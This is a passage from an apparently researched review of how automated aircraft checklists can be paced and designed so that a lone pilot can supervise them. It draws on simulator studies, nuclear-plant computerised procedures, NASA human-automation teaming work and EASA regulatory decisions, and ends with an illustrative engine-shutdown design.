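Casner and Schooler think the figures are probably higher on ordinary flights, because these pilots knew that someone was evaluating them and the arrival was short and demanding. The comparison between levels of automation is less reliable than the percentages suggest, because pilots chose the level themselves and only 24 of the 144 answers came from pilots planning their own descent. The study also did not test what the pilots knew about their situation. Their unrelated thoughts were associated with good performance, so they may have been choosing safe moments to think about something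 else.

A related study, Casner (2014), gives more reason for concern. Pilots did the mental work of flying without automation, such as keeping track of their position without a map display. How well they did was associated with how much their thoughts had wandered when they used automation. This association doesn't show that mind wandering eroded their skills, since less skilled pilots may also be more inclined to let their minds wander.

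During an engine failure, a slow checklist is unlikely to make a pilot's mind wander. When pilots in the New York simulator were missing an altitude or speed, only two of their 28 answers were about something unrelated, and half were about the task at hand. The greater risk during a failure is that the checklist holds the pilot's attention, as it did at Cranfield. Mind-wandering matters more during hours of uneventful cruise, when a lone pilot may have to start supervising a checklist at short notice.

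Having less to do doesn't always make pilots slower to notice trouble, either. In *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight* (van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues, 2025), 20 pilots flew a simulated light aircraft in which one engine gradually lost power without any alert. They took about 20 seconds on average to notice, whether they were flying by hand or using the autopilot. When flying by hand, most noticed by feeling the aircraft roll and yaw, but with the autopilot on, most saw the change on an engine gauge, perhaps because they had more attention to spare for the gauges.

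Ice, however, caused no obvious change on the displays. Pilots noticed it about eight seconds sooner when flying by hand, a difference just short of statistical significance. With the autopilot on, eight of the 20 pilots noticed the ice only when the aircraft began to stall. Freeing a pilot's attention therefore helps most when the problem is visible on the instruments.

The Cranfield software could have performed two to four checklist steps in the 20 seconds the pilots took to notice a failing engine. These pilots had practised calling out failures and had no checklist to supervise, so a pilot who was also checking those steps might well have taken longer.

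### Why the lone pilot has the least room

A lone pilot has to fit the checklist and the flying into the same minute. Let *b* be the share of time that flying, radio calls and other work take up, and *s* the checking time. For the pilot to keep up on average, the step interval *d* has to satisfy

*d* ≥ *s* ÷ (1 − *b*)

With eight-second checks, the shortest workable interval grows quickly as the pilot gets busier:

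| Share of time taken by other work | Shortest interval (seconds) | Time for six steps |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 1 minute |
| 50% | 16 | 1 minute 36 seconds |
| 80% | 40 | 4 minutes |

These are averages, so a long radio call could still make the pilot miss a step. They also leave out any time the pilot spends watching the countdown. Even so, they show why it is hard to design for a lone pilot. When a failure pushes the other work from 50 to 80 per cent of the pilot's time, the interval has to more than double, which lengthens the checklist when the pilot has the least time for it. Much of this problem disappears when the pilot flying hands the radio and the checklist to a colleague.

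*Status and Prospect of Human Factors Engineering Research on Single Pilot Operations* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reviews simulator studies from NASA and elsewhere that compared one-pilot and two-pilot flying. Most pilots found the workload of flying alone acceptable in normal conditions, but in non-normal situations and emergencies they generally reported clearly more workload than with a second pilot. Reitsma adds that pilots flying alone take longer to complete checklists and make worse decisions than a crew of two.

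In one series of NASA experiments, pilots handled non-normal situations with a colleague either beside them or at a ground station. They could complete the flights either way, and separation made no significant difference to performance, but they preferred to sit together. A remote partner could therefore take over some of the cross-checking. Other research in the review suggests that someone on the ground helping an aircraft in trouble should have no other duties, which would reduce the savings from removing that person from the cockpit.

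Xu and colleagues caution that the simulator studies covered few extreme situations and measured workload in different ways, which makes them hard to compare. They also found little research on boredom and fatigue in a lone pilot during a quiet cruise. None of the studies they describe varied the pace of an automated checklist.

A second pilot also does work that a workload ratio doesn't measure. Pechlivanis, Ziakkas and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation of Human–AI Teaming in the Single Pilot Operations Era*, write that two pilots keep correcting each other's understanding of the situation and notice when the other's performance starts to decline. They base this on earlier research, not new workload measurements. If they are right, a lone pilot who falls behind an automated checklist may also be slow to realise it, because no second pilot is there to notice.

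The European regulator's three-year study of reduced crews found that with current cockpits, a level of safety equal to that of two pilots "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated", according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025). AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) reports that the unresolved problems included fatigue, pilot incapacitation and the absence of cross-checks. The AFM headline goes further than the study, which found only that the evidence falls short and left open whether better cockpits could change the conclusion.

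*EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025) reports that in January 2025 EASA had already moved its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030. EASA now plans to concentrate on new cockpit technology for flights with two pilots. In the longer term, it still sees a possible role for other kinds of crew, with a "smart cockpit" that relieves workload and monitors the pilot's alertness. If automated checklists reach European airliners before 2030, a second pilot will therefore probably be on board to supervise them.

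### Is there a best pace?

The experiments with unmanned vehicles only partly support the idea that performance peaks at a moderate speed, with overload at faster speeds and boredom at slower ones. Operators destroyed the most hostile targets when they started with 45 seconds between prompts, but 120 seconds worked about as well for finding and tracking targets. *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Maere, Clare and Cummings) reports that more frequent replanning led to more destroyed targets but poorer tracking. The best pace therefore depended on which result mattered more.

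A checklist involves the same kind of choice. A fast pace limits the damage to an overheating engine, while a slow one gives the pilot a better chance of noticing that the software has selected the wrong engine. Whether speed or time to check matters more depends on the failure and the step, and the pilot's other work can change from minute to minute.

The evidence supports a minimum interval between steps more firmly than an optimal one. If the pilot has to approve or veto a step, the interval has to be long enough for the slowest likely check and the pilot's other work, so half a second is too short. No experiment has found the point at which a checklist becomes too slow. That point might come within seconds for a spreading fire, whereas the Cranfield pilots were content to leave their engine running until they had arranged a descent.

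## Designs that let the pilot keep up

Designers can make the software wait at some or all of the steps until the pilot is ready, so they don't have to find one interval between steps that suits every failure. Nuclear power plants offer the best comparison, because their operators also follow written procedures when equipment fails, and some computerised versions of these procedures can run a sequence of steps.

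### Computerised procedures in nuclear plants

The engineering standard IEEE 1786 divides computerised procedures into three types, which Gertman, Le Blanc and Boring (2011) set out in *Review of Computerized Procedure Guidelines for Nuclear Power Plant Control Rooms*. Type 1 displays the procedure's text on a screen. Type 2 also shows live plant readings and checks whether each step's conditions hold, but the operator uses separate controls to act. Type 3 has controls built into the procedure and can run a predefined sequence on the operator's command.

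A sensed checklist on a modern airliner is closest to Type 2. The Delft prototype, with its start button, resembles Type 3. The Cranfield prototype went beyond Type 3 because it started by itself.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has its own five-level scale, which also covers how much control operators have while the automation runs. Under "operation by consent", the automation acts when operators direct it to. Under "operation by exception", it runs mostly by itself, but operators must approve critical decisions. The NRC's older review, *Computer-Based Procedure Systems*, found some evidence that operators worked faster and with less mental effort when a computer presented the procedure. However, many of the studies had weak methods, and the review did not settle how much of a procedure to automate.

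Gertman and colleagues later proposed 13 extra guidelines, several of them about automated steps. They recommended showing operators the goal of a running sequence, its progress, which branch the system has chosen, and what would happen if they overrode it. They also recommended locking an on-screen control while one operator is using it, so that a colleague can't reverse the action by accident. None of the 13 guidelines sets a pace or a minimum time for checking.

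*A Comparison of Three Types of Computer-Based Procedures* (Hall, Boring and colleagues, 2023) tested all three types on a simplified reactor simulator. Most of the 27 participants were interns at a US national laboratory, and 19 had no nuclear experience. Each participant used one type of procedure to start the reactor three times and to respond three times to a loss of feedwater, the water supplied to the plant's steam generators.

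| Average result | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| Mental workload (10-point scale) | 5.78 | 5.08 | 4.67 |
| Self-rated situation awareness | 5.57 | 6.14 | 5.23 |
| Time for startup (seconds) | 545 | 543 | 516 |
| Time for loss of feedwater (seconds) | 540 | 535 | 493 |

Workload was lowest with Type 3, but Hall and colleagues report significant differences only between Type 1 and each of the other two. Participants rated their awareness significantly higher with Type 2 than with Type 3 during startup, but not when both scenarios were combined. The reactor tripped, or shut down abruptly, least often with Type 2. The differences in time were not significant.

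Hall and colleagues suggest that Type 2 may be the "sweet spot", possibly because its users had to go to the separate controls to act and so saw more of the plant, much as a pilot who reaches for a switch has to look at it. But the evidence is preliminary. They analysed about 150 trials as though each came from a different person, which overstates the certainty of results from only 27 people. Their Type 3 procedure also had only limited automation, so the experiment provides little evidence about supervising a long automated sequence.

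### A start button

A start button, which the Cranfield pilots asked for, lets the pilot read the list, finish more urgent work and then begin. It has little downside when the pilot is alert, but if the pilot forgets the checklist or passes out, the software does nothing.

The Delft pilots had such a button and liked the system. But every pilot with the automated checklist had the button, so the trial can't show how much the button itself helped. The button also controls only when the sequence starts. If each switch takes half a second and a radio call comes one second after the pilot presses the button, a six-step sequence will be finished by the end of the call.

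### Releasing one step at a time

The software can instead wait for the pilot before every step. The pilot then can't fall behind, and a slow check takes no time away from the next one.

An NRC experiment comes closest to testing this. *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, by Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, reports that 45 students with no experience of running a nuclear plant worked through a 25-step emergency procedure in a simulated control room. Each student was to work through it twice. In one version, the student had to approve or override the automation at each step. In the other, the automation went ahead unless the student overrode it within a set time, as in the Cranfield countdown.

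Participants felt more rushed with the veto, rating time pressure at 28 out of 100, compared with 19 when they had to approve each step. Their overall workload scores on the same questionnaire did not differ significantly, although a simpler workload rating taken during the task was higher with the veto. They also responded faster with the veto, taking 7.3 seconds on average compared with 8.8. For steps that involved moving a control, the difference was about 1.8 seconds. If pilots took that much longer to release each step individually, a six-step checklist would take about 11 seconds more, a small delay given that the Cranfield pilots were content to leave the engine running.

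Approving each step may also take attention from other work. The participants had to watch 12 gauges and tap any that fell below 20 per cent. Schreck, Matthews and colleagues (2025) report on the same experiment in a journal article, *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant Operation*. They found that participants took 12.5 seconds to respond to a gauge when they had to approve steps and 10.1 seconds with the veto. They describe this difference as significant, but Watkins and colleagues do not. A pilot who has to keep returning to the checklist may likewise be slower to notice that the speed is falling.

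The automation gave a wrong result on two of the 25 steps, but Watkins and colleagues measured performance only by response time. The experiment therefore can't show which version helped people catch mistakes, the main reason to make software wait. In earlier work, airline pilots often approved conflicting instructions when time was short, which gives some reason to doubt that waiting helps.

### Hold points before critical switches

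A hold point is a place in an automated sequence where the software stops until the operator tells it to continue. An automated engine shutdown could run its easily reversible steps without approval, then stop before cutting off the fuel. The pilot would then have as long as necessary to check the step that could do the most harm.

*A Levels-of-Automation Framework for Computerized Procedure Systems in Small Modular Reactors* (Choi and Kim, 2026) includes hold points among 22 functions of a computerised procedure. Choi and Kim trace the idea to guidance that the Electric Power Research Institute drafted in 2007. In their framework, hold points become fully useful once software can operate equipment. The framework is a design proposal that they plan to test with operators in a simulator.

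The software should have a hold point before any step that the pilot would not have time to undo. The aircraft also has to remain safe for as long as the hold lasts, so the software should not stop just after it has disconnected the autothrottle and pulled back one thrust lever. It would be better to stop before disconnecting the autothrottle, or after the pilot has set the thrust on the other engine.

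Choi and Kim recommend less automation for emergency procedures than for routine ones, to keep operators in charge of high-stakes decisions. They cite the NRC experiment as favouring consent in an emergency, although it found a benefit to each approach. They also point out that some new reactors can tolerate slow operators. The cooling system of SMART, a Korean design, can remove heat for 72 hours without operator action. If an airliner loses an engine while flying higher than the other engine can sustain, it will start to descend or slow down much sooner than that, so a cockpit designer can't assume that waiting is safe.

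No published trial appears to have tested hold points on an automated aircraft checklist. Their main advantage over having the pilot release every step is that they require the pilot's attention less often, which should make it easier to check properly each time.

### Grouping harmless steps

If only some steps need the pilot's separate approval, the software can group the rest. Choi and Kim describe a system in which the operator presses an "Execute" button for each block of steps. In a six-step checklist with two critical switches, a pilot could approve each switch separately and the other four steps together, which takes three approvals instead of six.

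The Delft prototype already ran its steps as a group after a single press. But the trial compared it only with a manual checklist, so the results can't show whether grouping the steps made the automation easier to supervise.

Steps that are harmless separately may be harmful together. For example, switching off one of two electrical supplies may be safe unless an earlier step has switched off the other. The designer therefore has to check the combined effect of each group of steps, including when another system has already failed. The display should also show that effect before the pilot approves the group, because pilots are particularly poor at noticing when automation will do more than they expect.

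Software can run an approved group of steps quickly if the pilot would still have time to correct a mistake afterwards. The pilot then checks the result once instead of following each switch. This takes less attention, but it makes the cause of an unexpected warning harder to find. The cause is easier to find in a short group of related steps than in a long one that affects several systems.

### Pausing without switching everything off

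A pause button, which the Cranfield prototype lacked, would let the pilot stop the sequence, look at the switch, and then continue, skip the step or take over by hand.

A fast cockpit checklist would be safer if it stopped as soon as the pilot interrupted it and asked for confirmation afterwards. Gertman and colleagues recommend asking first, so that nobody stops an automatic sequence by accident, and that may suit a control room. But if a pilot took two seconds to read and answer the question, software running at the Delft pace would move four more switches in the meantime. An accidental pause would usually waste a few seconds, while a delayed one could let the software carry out the step that worried the pilot.

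Their advice to show the effect of an override is more useful here. For example, a pilot who pauses an engine shutdown needs to know that the left generator is off and that the autothrottle is no longer holding the speed.

The sequence should resume only when the pilot tells it to, because a timer would bring back the problem the pause was meant to solve. A busy pilot may then forget a paused checklist, but a reminder could help, such as a line that stays on the main alert display. Gertman and colleagues similarly suggest a list of every active procedure, with a link back to each. Nobody appears to have tested this kind of pause with pilots.

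### Showing what the aircraft is doing

A summary at the end of a sequence can show the pilot which systems have changed and what the aircraft can still do. It should use measurements wherever possible. "Left hydraulic pressure zero" is more informative than "left pump off", which might reflect only the position of a switch.

NASA tested a related idea by replacing some checklist text with diagrams of the aircraft's systems. Etherington and colleagues moved notes that listed failed equipment into a diagram, which shortened the checklist for unreliable airspeed by half and the one for a hydraulic failure by a quarter. The diagrams also gave figures such as landing distance, which crews would otherwise have to look up in tables.

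Twelve airline crews flew a Boeing 737 simulator. Each crew handled one failure with standard displays and the other with the new ones, so six crews contributed to each result:

| | Standard displays | Diagrams and shorter checklists |
|---|---|---|
| Median time for the hydraulic checklist (minutes) | 8.0 | 4.7 |
| Median time for the airspeed checklist (minutes) | 6.6 | 2.5 |
| Crews that declared an emergency after the airspeed failure | 2 of 6 | 5 of 6 |

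The median times fell by 41 and 62 per cent, although the pilots still moved every switch themselves. These savings are larger than the 25 and 30 per cent that Linskens and colleagues quoted for this kind of display, which strengthens the case that the Delft pilots may have saved much of their time by having less to read. Designers may therefore be able to speed up a checklist considerably without making software act faster than a pilot can check.

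The size of the benefit is uncertain because every crew handled its first failure with the standard displays and its second with the new ones. By the second failure, the pilots had more practice with the simulator and electronic checklists, and they had already used the new displays on a normal flight. Workload ratings did not differ significantly between the displays.

The diagrams also helped only pilots who looked at them. One crew with the new displays responded to a false overspeed warning by descending before looking at the diagram or the checklist. The aircraft then did exceed its speed limit. Some pilots found the diagrams cluttered, because normal information stayed on the screen and the failure did not stand out enough.

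Moving essential information from the checklist to a system diagram also raises certification costs. Current aircraft can fly without these diagrams because the checklist contains everything the crew needs. A diagram that held essential information would become required equipment, which costs more to certify.

### Agreeing on a plan in advance

*Human-Automation Teaming*, by Battiste, Lachter and colleagues, summarises six NASA experiments on whether one pilot could fly an airliner with help from the ground. When crew members worked in separate places, they became unsure who was doing what and whether a colleague had finished an action. As the researchers added automation to the ground station, participants also began to distrust its suggestions and wonder about the reasons for them.

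The team responded with three principles. The automation should make its reasoning clear, the human and the automation should be able to exchange information, and the human should direct what the automation carries out. Under the last principle, which they call operator-directed execution, software can prepare and recommend an action, but the human authorises it.

They put this into practice with "plays", a sports term for plans that a team has agreed on beforehand. When an operator on the ground called one of 13 plays, a checklist appeared with the operator's tasks in white and the automation's in blue. Such a display might have helped the Cranfield pilot who watched a timer reach zero before realising that the step was one for the pilot to do. The colours would need more thought in an Airbus, where blue marks the actions the crew must take.

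In the last experiment, NASA put the tools on a tablet in a cockpit simulator, along with a checklist that could do some of the pilot's tasks. Twelve airline pilots each flew three abnormal situations with the tools and three without. The pilots preferred having the tools, but their ratings of workload, situation awareness and trust did not differ with and without them. Battiste and colleagues also write that the pilots reported less workload with the tools, which is hard to reconcile with those ratings.

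Tokadlı, Dorneich and Matessa tested a similar Playbook interface with 20 pilots, who could call and modify plays while working with an automated teammate. The pilots preferred it for collaborating with the automation and said in interviews that human-like communication was important for making decisions. Neither study shows that plays help a pilot catch a wrong step, because pilots can prefer an interface and feel comfortable with it without checking its steps any better.

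Plays could still be useful for setting the pace. A pilot could decide before takeoff, with time to think, that the software may handle routine electrical steps quickly but must stop before operating any engine control. But an agreement made on the ground may not fit the failure that occurs, and the pilot may not remember its details hours later.

### A pace that adapts

Software could also slow down when the pilot is busy and speed up when the pilot is free. The simplest version would pause the countdown while the pilot talks on the radio. If an eight-second call began as a ten-second countdown started, the pilot would have ten seconds left to check the step after the call instead of two. The software could detect that the radio was transmitting, so it wouldn't need to guess what the pilot was thinking.

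This rule would miss much of the pilot's work, such as listening to a controller, comparing airports or trying to work out why the aircraft is rolling. More advanced systems could use eye tracking or a model of workload, but a pilot can glance at a switch without understanding it. In the US Army experiment where software moved tasks between itself and the pilot, the aviators understood the situation less well when the software did so without their consent.

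A changing pace is also less predictable. A pilot who has learned to expect ten seconds before each action may be surprised when the software shortens the wait to five. Battiste and colleagues repeat a warning from earlier research that adaptive systems inherently take some of the authority to delegate away from the human. They prefer automation that changes its behaviour when the operator asks or as agreed beforehand.

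A cautious design could add time to a minimum interval when the pilot was busy, but never shorten it. It would have to stop adding time if the failure became more dangerous. The software should then prompt the pilot to decide, because no workload formula can determine whether losing an engine is worse than acting without a check.

### From prototypes to working aircraft

Developers are already flying software that takes on more of a pilot's job. Muntean's *AI is learning to fly airplanes* describes a CNN reporter's flight over Rhode Island in a small Cessna Caravan fitted with a system from Merlin Labs. The test pilot kept his hands off the controls while the software handled many normal flying tasks.

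Merlin's chief technology officer, Tim Burns, described the company's approach as "co-pilot first, not an empty cockpit" in Runway Girl Network's *Merlin Labs sees incremental path to pilot free passenger flights* (2026). Merlin is aiming first at cargo, firefighting, medical and agricultural flights, many of which have only one pilot. That pilot would supervise the software without a colleague to cross-check it.

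In August 2026, Merlin said that New Zealand's aviation authority had settled how the company must prove its AI systems safe. AIN's *Merlin Clears a Certification Hurdle for AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reports that the milestone covers the software that handles radio calls with air traffic control. Such software could give a lone pilot more time to monitor an automated checklist. If it cut the pilot's other work from 50 to 20 per cent of the time, steps that each take eight seconds to check could run every ten seconds instead of every 16. Some of that gain would disappear if the pilot also had to check the software's radio calls.

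In Europe, EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning separates systems that assist a person from those that act alongside one. Among systems that carry out actions, it distinguishes those where the person directs the decision from those where the person only supervises it. EASA also asks developers to decide when an explanation will reach the user, given the urgency of the situation and the user's needs, but the guidance does not set a specific time in seconds.

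In November 2025, EASA proposed turning this approach into formal specifications. It took comments until February 2026, with a second proposal to follow for particular areas of aviation. Even once adopted, the specifications might not apply to a checklist that follows fixed rules, because EASA wrote them for machine learning. They would matter more for software that learned to recognise failures and chose the checklist itself. For fixed software, the main requirements would be the ordinary certification rules on predictable behaviour and the crew's ability to intervene.

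### An engine shutdown, redesigned

The following illustrative design combines several of these remedies. Nobody has tested it, and the checklist is much simpler than a real one. A lone pilot is cruising in a twin-engine airliner when a warning shows that the left engine's oil is too hot.

| Stage | What happens | What starts the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | The display lists the steps and their side effects, with no countdown. The pilot arranges a descent and disconnects the autothrottle. | The pilot selects the faulty engine and presses start. |
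| Reduce thrust | The software slowly pulls back the left thrust lever while the pilot sets the right engine to maximum continuous thrust. | The software stops at a hold point. The pilot checks both engines and releases the fuel cut-off. |
| Cut off fuel | The software shuts off fuel to the left engine and shows that its generator and hydraulic pump will stop. | The pilot approves the remaining steps as a group. |
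| Tidy up | The software switches off the left air-conditioning unit, starts a small backup engine that drives a generator, and adjusts the collision-avoidance system for flight on one engine. | The group finishes, or the pilot pauses it. |
| Review | The display shows measured changes, anything that did not work, and the tasks left for the pilot. | The pilot closes the checklist. |

The pilot prepares for the loss of thrust before any control moves. This addresses the problem that let the aircraft drift below its altitude at Cranfield. The thrust lever moves before the fuel switch because a mistake with the lever is easier to reverse.

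A 40-second radio call at the hold point would delay the shutdown but leave the aircraft in a manageable state, with the left engine idling, the right one providing thrust and the descent under way. The oil might cool enough to make the shutdown unnecessary. If the engine caught fire, the pilot would need a different checklist with less waiting.

If the pilot spent eight seconds checking each of the software's five actions, the checks would take 40 seconds. In this design, the pilot spends eight seconds each on the choice of engine, the fuel cut-off and the final review, for a total of 24 seconds. Reading the list, approving the group and flying the aircraft take extra time in either case.

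The start button would require the pilot to choose an engine, because a button marked "OK" is too easy to press without looking. The display would show the instruments for both engines without highlighting either, and the software would not continue if the pilot's choice differed from its own. This would provide some of the protection of a second opinion. It would fail if a faulty sensor gave false readings to both the software and the pilot, or if the pilot had already seen the software's choice in the warning and repeated it.

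Approval can also become a habit. Suppose one release in 10,000 is wrong and each checklist has two releases. A pilot would meet a wrong one about once in 5,000 checklists, and would learn from all the others that pressing the button is safe. Airline crews already sometimes answer a checklist item without looking at it, even with a colleague beside them.

Engine shutdowns alone are too rare to make pressing "OK" a habit. Pilots would more likely form the habit on everyday checklists that use the same button. Designers could require a different action for critical switches, and instructors could plant mistakes in simulator sessions so that approving a step is sometimes wrong. But pilots would practise the special action too, and with enough practice it might become just as automatic.
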